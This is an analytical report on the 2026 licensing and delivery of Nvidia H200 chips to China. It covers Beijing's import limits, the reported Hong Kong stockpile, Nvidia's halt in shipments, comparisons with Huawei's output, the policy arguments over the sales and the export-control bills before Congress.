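Beijing also planned to control how companies used the chips. They could train models on H200s but would have to run them on Chinese processors. The training could involve only "public data, not sensitive data such as Chinese customer information", according to the report, as quoted by Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy.

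Accounts differ on how strict the first condition was. Trivium China and TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Allow NVIDIA H200 Imports* (2026) both describe the chips as for training only. Reuters' later summary in AsiaOne describes a milder condition, that Beijing wanted companies to prioritise Chinese processors for inference. A strict rule would be difficult to enforce, because the same H200 can both train models and answer users' questions. But even a preference would have reduced the number of H200s that companies could justify, because chips wanted for inference would no longer count as a need.

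The condition on data may have been just as awkward for internet companies. Much of a chatbot's training can be done with publicly available text, but a video app's recommendation system learns from what its users watch. ByteDance presumably could not have trained such a system on H200s under these terms.

Analysts saw the plan as a compromise. Shi Shenchang, an export-control lawyer at Co-Effort Law Firm in Shanghai, told the South China Morning Post that Chinese chips were unlikely to make up for the country's shortage of computing power in the near term. Others expected the limited imports to ease the bottleneck in training while Chinese chipmakers developed better products. Trivium China thought Beijing was giving up little, because Chinese companies would keep the market for inference chips and the small number of imports would stop Nvidia from crowding them out of training. President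 Trump, meanwhile, could present the sales as a success.

A Beijing cap of 200,000 chips would have been small compared with what the United States allowed. Three customers buying their full US allowance of 75,000 each would have exceeded the cap, and the US approvals for Nvidia and AMD chips released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee totaled more than four times as many. Selling 200,000 chips would have left Nvidia with at least half a million of its original stock unsold in China.

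The plan also allowed for less than half as many chips as Beijing had reportedly approved for three companies in January. The January figure may have been the amount the companies had requested, since The Information's July report also points to requests of a little over 400,000. Beijing may have accepted the applications in January, which the sources understood as approval, and decided only in the summer to grant less than half. No source has confirmed this. Alternatively, Beijing may have approved 400,000 chips and then reduced the number as its own chipmakers improved or as the companies objected to the conditions.

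Trivium China cautioned that it would not consider the matter settled "until money and chips start changing hands". The figure of "fewer than 200,000" was also a forecast of the total that a series of approvals might reach. Nothing in the reports indicates that officials had set a ceiling beyond which they would refuse applicants.

### No published cap

Beijing does not appear to have published a purchase cap by November 2026. On 6 November, Reuters was still citing The Information's July report for the Chinese limit, which it would be unlikely to do if there were an official figure. The two government bodies most likely to know, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, did not respond to Reuters's questions. By then several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, but Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

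The volume rules that Nikkei described in January may have remained a draft, or officials may have adopted them as internal guidance and applied them through individual approvals. The two would look much the same from outside. Without a published total, a company still waiting could not tell whether officials had turned it down, were delaying their decision, or had already promised the chips to someone else.

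## What became of the orders by the end of 2026?

By November 2026 Chinese companies had probably received between 30,000 and 90,000 H200s with Beijing's permission, less than 5 percent of the two million in the Reuters story. Nvidia had stopped shipping, and two sources said another 600,000 were in Hong Kong.

### The first deliveries

As of May, Nvidia had delivered no H200s to the companies with US clearance and had earned no revenue from the chip in China. On 14 July Under Secretary Kessler told Congress that exports to China and Hong Kong had been minimal. Unless his figures were badly out of date, Nvidia cannot have had a large stock in Hong Kong by then.

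The first substantial deliveries came soon afterwards. On 18 August the Financial Times reported, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks. A few other Chinese technology companies could soon get similar shipments, according to Reuters' summary in Deccan Chronicle.

Ten thousand chips fill 1,250 eight-chip modules. For ByteDance, that was half of its preliminary order of December 2025, a tenth of what the United States reportedly allowed it to buy, and less than a twentieth of the more than 200,000 chips it had told Nvidia it was interested in. Two companies with different needs are unlikely to have asked for the same amount, so officials in Beijing probably set the number.

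Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest of their US allowance outside the mainland, to leave room in the mainland market for Chinese chipmakers. Since Washington had ruled out H200s for Chinese data centres abroad, Hong Kong was the only place acceptable to both governments.

The crowded city was a better place to store the chips than to use them, because it could not easily supply enough power for them at short notice. At Bloomberg's ratio of about 100 megawatts for 75,000 H200s, 600,000 would need around 800 megawatts.

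### 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

Reuters reported on 6 November, in the article carried by AsiaOne, that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. That is 30 percent of the reported orders, and the chips would be worth $16.2 billion at $27,000 each.

Support for the article's claims varies, as it did in the original order story. Two people gave the figure of 600,000. Three said China had let some chips in during recent months, but only one said several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Three people also said small quantities had travelled through intermediaries and indirect routes, but none gave a number. The Hong Kong government, Nvidia and the Chinese companies did not respond to Reuters' questions.

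The Financial Times had already reported the same figure of 10,000 for ByteDance and Tencent in August, so November's single-source claim is probably sound. No other outlet has corroborated the stockpile figure.

If Kessler was right in July, nearly all of these chips reached Hong Kong in the 115 days before the Reuters article, an average of about 5,200 chips, or 650 modules, a day. Every shipment also had to pass through a US laboratory. The pace is high but possible, since Nvidia had most of the chips in stock at the start of the year.

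The number also matches Nvidia's reported stock in December 2025, about 600,000 H200s excluding GH200s. Nvidia may have moved to Hong Kong the stock it had set aside for China. But both figures are round, and Nvidia had since made about 250,000 more chips and sold some, so the match may be a coincidence.

If chips in Hong Kong count towards the US volume cap, which CNAS estimated at 850,000 chips, the stockpile would have used about 70 percent of it.

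### Prices on the mainland

While the chips sat in Hong Kong, H200s on the mainland became much more expensive. By the end of October, sellers there were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one of Reuters' sources.

This price is for a whole server, which also contains ordinary processors, memory, networking and a power supply, so it is not directly comparable with the 1.5 million yuan that Nvidia had quoted for a module. But those parts explain little of the gap. In late 2025 a server cost a third as much, or about 2 million yuan, and a module alone cost over 1.75 million on the grey market, so the other parts added perhaps 250,000 yuan. Even if they had since doubled in price, a company buying a module from Nvidia at the December price could have assembled the server for about 2 million yuan.

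Permission to import one module was therefore worth around 4 million yuan on paper, or about 5 billion yuan for a company that received 10,000 chips. Sums this large may help explain why some chips travelled by indirect routes.

The 6 million yuan is an asking price from a single source, and it reflects a market with very few chips for sale. If Beijing had released the Hong Kong stock, the price would have fallen steeply. The price is good evidence that some buyers badly wanted H200s, but it does not show that Chinese companies would have bought two million.

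Blackwell servers, which US export controls barred from sale to China, cost even more, at over 20 million yuan each. If these servers had eight B200s, a buyer paid more than three times the price of an H200 server for about 2.3 times the arithmetic speed. These buyers were evidently willing to pay extra for the newer chip, and they may also have been paying for the smugglers' risk.

### The US rules of 16 November

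On Monday 16 November BIS moved to restrict another route to Nvidia's chips, the data centres abroad that rented them out to Chinese companies.

US rules already covered Chinese companies that bought chips outside China. In guidance dated 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips meant for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Exporters therefore needed a licence to sell the chips to a Malaysian subsidiary of ByteDance, but an independent Malaysian company could buy them and rent the computing power to ByteDance over the internet. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced a bill to close this gap, told Congress that physical export controls did not apply to remote access, the Associated Press reported (Tang, 2026).

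The new rule made three changes:

| | Before 16 November | From 16 November |
|---|---|---|
| Exports to data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies | No controls on remote access | Restrictions if the data centre provides "significant volumes" of computing |
| Customers of those data centres | No general duty to identify them | The data centre must identify its end users |
| Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | BIS was not enforcing its country-based licence requirements, except for buyers with a Chinese or other embargoed parent | Additional licence requirements |

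The phrase "significant volumes" comes from CNN's account, as cited in ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). How much the rule restricts depends largely on what volumes BIS considers significant. BIS justified requiring licences for the five countries by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold there were more likely to reach buyers the United States had not approved.

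Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described the measure as an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force first and revise after public comment. The rule took effect immediately.

The rule was about data centres in third countries. BIS said it was meant to stop companies from using "remote computing arrangements" there to get around existing restrictions. Direct H200 sales to approved customers in China fell outside that purpose, so the rule alone does not explain why Nvidia stopped them, although the company announced the halt only a day later.

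The rule would have given the companies that had ordered H200s more reason to want the chips in Hong Kong, since they would have had less computing power to rent overseas.

### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive since replacing Jensen Huang the week before, told analysts that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October. She also said on the call, "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". Reuters noted that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

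Nvidia accounted for the halt in its forecast. It expected revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3 percent, for the next quarter and assumed none from data-centre computing products in China, according to its results statement, reproduced in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). That quarter runs to the end of January 2027, so Nvidia did not expect any revenue from the Hong Kong chips before then, whoever owned them.

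Nvidia could easily afford to stop. The $2.4 billion was about 2 percent of its reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, and less than the margin of error in its forecast for the next quarter, $3.9 billion in either direction.

The simplest explanation for the decision is that Beijing refused to approve large imports. With 600,000 chips already waiting in Hong Kong, Nvidia had nothing to gain from sending more and would have paid a tariff on each one.

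Politics in Washington may also have contributed. Huang had been the main advocate of selling to China, and told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country". On the day of the earnings call, Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, said the board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle.

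The US volume cap is a less likely reason. Even if 90,000 chips were sold in the quarter, adding the 600,000 in Hong Kong gives 690,000, which is below every published estimate of the cap.

Chinese demand and the US licences remained in place after the halt. Chips already in Hong Kong could still enter the mainland if Beijing changed its mind, without Nvidia sending any more from the United States.

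### How many chips were delivered?

Nvidia has not published the number of H200s it sold to China, but its revenue gives an estimate:

Chips sold ≈ $2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000

That is 4.4 percent of two million. At the Financial Times' lower price of around $20,000 a chip, the number rises to 120,000, or 6 percent. The number would be lower if the "Hopper products" included other equipment or some H20s. Nvidia may also have sold a few H200s in the previous quarter, but Kessler's testimony makes it unlikely that there were many.

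The other way to estimate deliveries is to add up what companies received. If "several" companies means three to six, and each received about 10,000 chips, Beijing had admitted 30,000 to 60,000 by early November. Chips that came by indirect routes would add to that total, though Reuters' sources described the quantities as small.

These two estimates are fairly consistent. Nvidia could have sold 89,000 chips, of which 50,000 had reached the mainland and the rest were still in Hong Kong or with server makers. The figure of 600,000 is much harder to reconcile. If Nvidia had sold all of those chips for $2.4 billion, it would have charged only $4,000 each.

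The counts differ partly because a shipment, a sale and an import are different events. Suppose Nvidia sends 1,000 chips from the United States to a warehouse in Hong Kong. ByteDance buys 300 of them, and Chinese customs lets in 100 of those. A US official would count 1,000 exports, Nvidia would report revenue from 300 chips, and ByteDance would have 100 to use on the mainland.

Under normal accounting rules, a company records revenue when the buyer takes control of the goods. If a customer pays in advance for a chip that Nvidia still controls, Nvidia has the cash but cannot yet count the order as a sale.

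So most of the chips in Hong Kong may still have belonged to Nvidia, which is the most likely explanation if the figure of 600,000 is right. At $6,750 a chip, Nvidia would have paid about $4 billion in tariffs before selling them, nearly as much as the $4.5 billion charge it took on the H20 in 2025. The tariffs would have been lower if customs had valued the chips closer to what they cost to make. Even so, it is odd that, less than 18 months after that loss, Nvidia would send so many chips to the border of a country that had not agreed to admit them.

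Earlier sales cannot account for the difference. Apart from the 89,000, Nvidia would have had to sell about 511,000 chips before the quarter began on 27 July, for roughly $13.8 billion. Nvidia's revenue rose by $14.6 billion in the previous quarter, from $81.6 billion to $96.2 billion, so H200s for China would have made up almost the entire increase. Nvidia would also have had to ship nearly all of them in the 12 days between Kessler's testimony and the end of that quarter. Large sales after 25 October are just as unlikely, because Nvidia forecast no such revenue.

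Alternatively, Nvidia may have sold chips to a licensed distributor, such as Lenovo or Foxconn, and left them out of the $2.4 billion for China. That would have been strange, because Kress was describing licensed sales, and chips shipped legally to Hong Kong needed a licence whoever handled them.

The figure of 600,000 may also be too high. The two sources could have included chips that Nvidia had reserved for Hong Kong but not yet sent, or repeated the old stock figure. A stockpile of 100,000 or 200,000 would fit much better with Nvidia's revenue and its August statement that it had made only "a fraction of the allowed shipments".

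| | Chips | Share of two million |
|---|---|---|
| Received by ByteDance and Tencent by August | about 20,000 | 1% |
| Received by several companies by November | 30,000 to 60,000, if "several" means three to six | 1.5% to 3% |
| Sold in the quarter to 25 October | about 89,000 at $27,000 each | 4.4% |
| In Hong Kong in early November | about 600,000 | 30% |

The doubt about Hong Kong hardly affects the number of chips that mainland companies could use. That number depends on what Beijing let in, and it was well below 100,000, judging by both the revenue and the reports of individual deliveries.

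### More than three million weaker cards

Chinese companies meanwhile turned to Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card that is less powerful than the H200 and complies with US export rules. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of the cards, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

That is roughly $11,700 a card, a little over 40 percent of the price of an H200. The total is about 65 percent of what two million H200s would have cost, and it came from only three companies.

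The order makes the December 2025 figure of two million H200s seem more plausible. It was hard to see then who would pay for so many chips, but ten months later three companies were reportedly prepared to spend $35 billion on a weaker product. Some of this demand was new, because the shortage of computing power had grown during the year, so the order does not prove that the same companies would have paid for H200s in early 2026.

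The card is also not a straightforward replacement. A company training a large model on weaker chips has to divide the work among more of them, and the chips then spend more of their time exchanging results. The work of running a finished model, called inference, is easier to divide because different cards can serve different users. The companies therefore probably wanted most of the cards for inference and still lacked chips for training.

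The new figure is open to the same doubts as the old one. It counts orders rather than deliveries, and it uses list prices, which large customers rarely pay in full. After a year in which almost none of their H200s arrived, the three companies had good reason to ask for more cards than they needed. Beijing could also block the cards, as it had blocked the H20.

Nvidia's forecast suggests that it did not expect to deliver most of the cards soon. If Nvidia classes them as data-centre computing products, it expected no revenue from them in China before the end of January 2027. If it classes them elsewhere, $35 billion of cards would equal more than a year of its sales outside the data-centre division, which were $8.2 billion in the quarter to October.

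## Who would have gained if the orders had been filled?

Chinese internet companies would have gained the most. Two million H200s would probably have given them more computing power than all of China's chipmakers could supply in 2026. Nvidia would have gained less than the size of the orders suggests. At $27,000 a chip, the orders came to $54 billion, but about a quarter of that would have gone to the US government in tariffs. It is less clear whether the United States as a whole would have gained, and officials, companies and think tanks argued about it all year.

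### Two million H200s against China's own chips

To compare the H200 with Chinese chips, analysts usually convert them by total processing performance (TPP):

H200-equivalents = number of chips × (TPP of each chip ÷ 15,832)

Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That gives it a TPP of about 8,000, so two Ascend 950s count as roughly one H200.

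In January CNAS averaged two forecasts to estimate that China would make 390,000 H200-equivalents in 2026. SemiAnalysis expected 300,000 of Huawei's older Ascend 910C. Bloomberg expected 600,000 of them plus 100,000 of a planned 910D, which CNAS assumed would match the H100, a chip with the same TPP as the H200. CNAS does not state its ratio for the 910C, but its average implies that each counts as about three-quarters of an H200. At that ratio, the SemiAnalysis forecast equals about 227,000 H200s and the Bloomberg forecast about 553,000, more than twice as many. Bloomberg's own analysts called the 600,000 unconfirmed, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*.

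The forecasts of Chinese AI chip output depended mostly on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis calculated that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year if they used all their advanced lines to do so, but Huawei could not get enough HBM for that many. CNAS warned that output could be much higher if China overcame this shortage.

Huawei partly got around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H200s. Half of them are 950PRs, which apparently use a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories could already make in quantity. Another 430,000 are 910Cs with foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. Only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM, and Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out during the year.

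| H200s | Compared with 390,000 (CNAS, all of China) | Compared with 880,000 (Epoch AI, Huawei only) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000,000 (reported orders) | 5.1 times | 2.3 times |
| 850,000 (CNAS estimate of the US cap) | 2.2 times | about equal |
| 200,000 (the most that Beijing's July plan might allow) | half | under a quarter |
| 50,000 (roughly what arrived) | 13% | 6% |

Epoch AI's newer estimate of 880,000 H200-equivalents weakens the critics' best-known number. McGuire calculated for the Council on Foreign Relations, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, that one million H200s would raise the computing power China installed in 2026 by 250 percent. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* gives a similar increase for 890,000. Both figures imply that China would otherwise have added about 400,000 H200-equivalents or slightly fewer. If Epoch AI's estimate is used instead,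 a million H200s would add about 115 percent. The true increase would be smaller still, because Epoch AI counts only Huawei among Chinese chipmakers. Cambricon, for example, reportedly planned to more than triple its output, though TrendForce doubted in *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) that it could get the factory capacity.

US capacity was far larger. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's 2026 output to be equivalent to 23 million H200s, which would put Huawei's output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. An estimate by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) also puts the figure at 4 percent, even with the generous assumption that Huawei makes two million chips.

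If three-quarters of Nvidia's output went to the United States, in line with the country's share of existing AI computing power, US buyers would get the equivalent of about 17 million H200s, or 20 times Huawei's production. Adding 850,000 H200s to China's supply would reduce that ratio to about 10, and adding two million would reduce it to 6. These ratios are rough because they ignore Google's chips, smuggled chips and the computers that Chinese companies rent abroad, but they show why each side of the debate could sound convincing. Filling the orders would have more than tripled China's new supply and still left the United States far ahead.

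### What the conversion misses

TPP accounts for the bit length of the numbers a chip processes. Huawei's 950PR performs 2,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, and the H200 performs almost exactly as many on 8-bit numbers. The two chips would look equal if bit length were ignored, but the 950PR has about half the TPP. Tom's Hardware places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200, but that ranking cannot be based on arithmetic speed, because the H100 and H200 have the same arithmetic speed.

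Chips with the same TPP can also differ in speed. A chip that performed 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and ran no faster on 8-bit ones would have the same TPP as an H200, but would do 8-bit work at half the speed.

Individual chips compare differently on memory bandwidth. The table combines Epoch AI's chip specifications with its production estimate, counting a 950 as half an H200 and a 910C as about three-quarters. These rounded ratios give a total slightly below Epoch AI's.

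| Huawei chip | Made in 2026 | H200-equivalents by arithmetic | H200-equivalents by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 375,000 | 250,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | 325,000 | 287,000 |
| 950DT | 320,000 | 160,000 | 267,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | 860,000 | 804,000 |

The totals are close, but the chips suit different jobs. When a model answers a user, it first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes the answer one token at a time, which takes a lot of memory bandwidth. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first step and the 950DT for the second. An H200 does both well and can also train models.

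Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips with networking. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips so closely that they can work almost as one machine, while an H200 module joins eight. Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in large systems. But CloudMatrix draws nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's comparable Blackwell system, according to Tom's Hardware.

Conversions of Ascend chips into H200-equivalents don't account for software, which favours Nvidia. Developers program Nvidia chips with CUDA, a set of tools that Nvidia has refined for many years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. Epoch AI reports that when the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. So 880,000 H200-equivalents of Ascend chips were probably worth a good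 deal less to a Chinese laboratory than 880,000 H200s.

### The case for selling

The best argument for the sales is that without them, Chinese laboratories would help Huawei close this software gap. Nvidia's tools are good partly because the world's leading AI laboratories use them and report their faults. If Chinese laboratories cannot buy Nvidia chips, they have to make Huawei's tools work instead, and Huawei gets the fault reports. Epoch AI is sceptical that Huawei can catch up this decade, but it describes the same process, which it calls "nascent", and thinks it could improve Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest.

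Huang made this argument on commercial grounds, telling the Associated Press that Nvidia had held about 95 percent of the Chinese market before US controls and that its Chinese competitors had since become "giants", according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). The Trump administration likewise argued that the restrictions had let Chinese companies gain ground, according to BISI's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China*.

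The think tank ITIF (2025) argued that a US ban gave Beijing what it wanted, because the Chinese government wanted its companies to buy domestic chips even when those chips were worse. ITIF also thought the risk of selling the H200 was modest, since it uses a design from 2022 and US companies would have the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. Fortune (2025) reported that Trump promised benefits for American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers.

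For this case to hold, Nvidia would have to sell enough chips to keep Chinese developers on CUDA, but not so many that they caught up with American developers. That would be difficult because the chips that keep a laboratory on Nvidia's software also help it train better models. None of these statements gives a number for either limit.

It also matters whether the H200s would have replaced Huawei's chips or added to them. If Huawei could sell every chip it had the memory to make, it would have lost few sales to the H200s in 2026, and China would have had both companies' chips. H200 sales could still have slowed Huawei by drawing the best developers away from its software, but that would have taken years, while the extra computing power would have been available as soon as data centres switched the chips on.

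### The case against

CNAS, a critic of the sales, noted that Chinese AI companies called the lack of chips their critical bottleneck. It calculated that the US cap would let China buy nearly as much computing power as OpenAI had in use at the end of 2025. It considered this enough to train models as good as the best American ones of the time.

IAPS estimated that 280,000 H200s would have given DeepSeek as much computing power as Colossus 2, a giant data centre owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, had in March 2026. It also estimated that with 100,000 chips, DeepSeek could in theory have served over 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI reportedly had. Both examples exceed the usual US limit of 75,000 chips per customer, so they were possible under the national cap but not under the licences that BIS was granting.

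The critics' argument about safeguards does not depend on the number of chips. The export rule relies on promises by the seller and the buyer, and US officials cannot inspect a data centre in China. CNAS described three ways in which the promises could fail:

- A buyer could pass the chips on, or could itself be a front. Huawei had probably obtained nearly three million TSMC-made chips through another Chinese company, Sophgo.
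- A buyer could keep the chips and rent them out over the internet. The rule expects cloud companies such as Alibaba to screen those users, but Chinese law requires them to assist the military and security services.
- A civilian company could do the military's work itself. A study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, found that nearly three-quarters of the organisations that had won several AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms that reported no state ownership.

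McGuire added that the Commerce Department would struggle to prove that any of the certifications were knowingly false. The rule would therefore block nearly all exports if officials applied it strictly and would protect very little if they did not.

As a partial remedy, CNAS suggested software that reports a chip's location. The software could reveal that a chip had been stolen or resold, but not who was using it remotely.

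IAPS also pointed to dozens of Chinese military tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models, which are good evidence that the military benefits from civilian AI. If the military can use a finished model, controlling who holds the chips offers little protection, which is a reason not to sell them. But DeepSeek had built those models without licensed H200s, so refusing the sales would not have stopped the military from using civilian models. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more broadly that hardware controls alone will not keep China from developing advanced AI.

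McGuire was more worried about precedent. He calculated that if the United States applied the same 50 percent formula to Blackwell chips a year later, China could buy 2.5 million Nvidia GB300s and increase the computing power it installed in 2027 by over 1,000 percent. CNAS conceded that the American lead would grow if exports stayed fixed while US computing power kept tripling every year, so in both accounts the danger comes mostly from possible future US sales.

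### Beijing and its own companies

Chinese AI companies and the Chinese government wanted different things. The companies needed computing power immediately, and the H200 was good value. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT. At that price, a company would pay $40,000 for enough 950DTs to match the arithmetic of one $27,000 H200. For work limited by memory bandwidth, the two chips would cost about the same for a given amount of work.

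For the government, each H200 sold was a possible lost sale for a Chinese chipmaker and a lost opportunity to improve Chinese software. A single company has little reason to help improve that software, because it is better off if its competitors struggle with Huawei's tools and it buys the improved version later. That may be why Beijing used pressure and import controls instead of leaving the choice to buyers.

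Beijing also had reason to doubt that the supply would be reliable. In *U.S. chip policy on China*, an opinion piece in the state magazine Beijing Review, Moretti (2026) complained of Washington's "yes-then-no approach" to chip exports. If China built its data centres around the H200, the next change of policy could cut off its supply. CNAS thought Beijing might be planning to buy American chips only until its own industry no longer needed them, and therefore rejected the idea that sales could keep China dependent on US technology.

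### How the arguments fared in 2026

Beijing's refusal to admit large numbers of H200s supports ITIF's account of what the Chinese government wanted, but it also undermines the policy ITIF was arguing for. Washington licensed hundreds of thousands of chips, and Chinese developers received perhaps 50,000. If Beijing decides how many chips enter, lifting a US ban cannot by itself keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software.

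The refusal was awkward for the critics too, because the large influx of chips they had warned about did not arrive, though US safeguards did little to prevent it.

Chinese chipmakers did well. The research firm IDC put Nvidia's share of China's market for data-centre AI chips at 34 percent in the first half of 2026 and Huawei's at 28 percent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). In late September, Huawei's Eric Xu said Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Xu relied on Huawei's own data and may have been referring to a later period than IDC's.

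According to Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), IDC also counted 1.016 million AI accelerators other than graphics processors in those six months, most of them from Chinese makers. Even at 0.4 of an H200 each, they would equal about 400,000 H200s, roughly what CNAS had expected from China in the whole year. This supports Epoch AI's higher estimate.

For much of the first half of 2026, the United States was willing to license H200s and Beijing was keeping them out, so the growth in these figures owes at least as much to Chinese policy as to American policy. Huang could cite the figures as proof that export controls had built up his rivals, but that claim is hard to accept in full. Earlier US controls may well have given Huawei its start, but the 2026 figures cannot separate the effects of the two countries' policies.

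Market share is also a poor guide to quality. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported in July that Chinese chips had passed half of the domestic market while Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models. By late October, sellers on the mainland were asking roughly three times as much for an H200 server as a year earlier, which is hard to explain if Ascend chips were a full substitute. The critics were probably right that the H200 offered something China could not make for itself, though we cannot tell from prices what buyers would have done with two million of them.

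Licensing records released in November show that the risk of diversion was rated "low" in every application from Nvidia and AMD, according to Inquisitr. BIS approved 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the total, for four companies on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the Pentagon added some of them only after BIS had approved their licences. A New York Times investigation found that the approved buyers and server assemblers also included firms with ties to blacklisted companies or to military suppliers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). BIS responded that several government agencies take part in its decisions, and Nvidia said that its limited shipments were legal.

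These records are strong evidence that screening before export was weak. They do not show what happened to any chip after it crossed the border, so they cannot be used to test the critics' main claim, that buyers would have misused the chips in China. The hope that sales would keep developers on CUDA was also untested. Fifty thousand chips, mostly at a few large companies that already knew Nvidia's software, are too few to show either effect.

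### Congress responds

Congress began to resist the sales within two weeks of Trump's announcement. On 19 December 2025 Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act. The bill would have required 30 days' notice for sales to adversaries of any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026) reported that Mast told a hearing the day after BIS released its rule that China would "likely overtake us in the AI arms race" if Nvidia could sell there freely. His committee approved the bill 42 to 2 a week later, despite White House opposition, according to Roll Call (2026).

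The bill then made little progress until a security scandal in November. Huang resigned over it on 12 November, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board. Lau and colleagues describe how the affair and the reports about approved buyers led both parties to push for tighter controls in the annual defence bill.

On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed to add them to the defence bill, as Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, explains. There are three:

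| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Have the Commerce Department set rules for tracking the location of exported advanced AI chips, or for monitoring stocks of them, to help find diverted chips |
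| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking machines in China, giving allied countries 150 days to bring their own controls into line |

Each bill addresses a different part of the argument over the H200. Location tracking is the partial remedy CNAS proposed in January. The MATCH Act targets China's own chip production, which, according to Mast in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), depends on foreign machines. If the act worked, it would address the complaint that export controls merely give Huawei the market, but it would also make every imported H200 more valuable to China.

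As of 4 December, none of the three bills was law. Congressional leaders expected to release the text of the defence package within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures had a good chance of passing if they stayed in the package. The year before, Nvidia had successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act. If the bills did not pass before the old Congress ended in January, Democrats, who won both chambers in November, would decide whether to start again.

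Under the package as Faisal describes it, BIS could still license the H200 case by case, but Congress would have 30 days to block each licence. Congress did not have that power when BIS approved nearly 880,000 chips.
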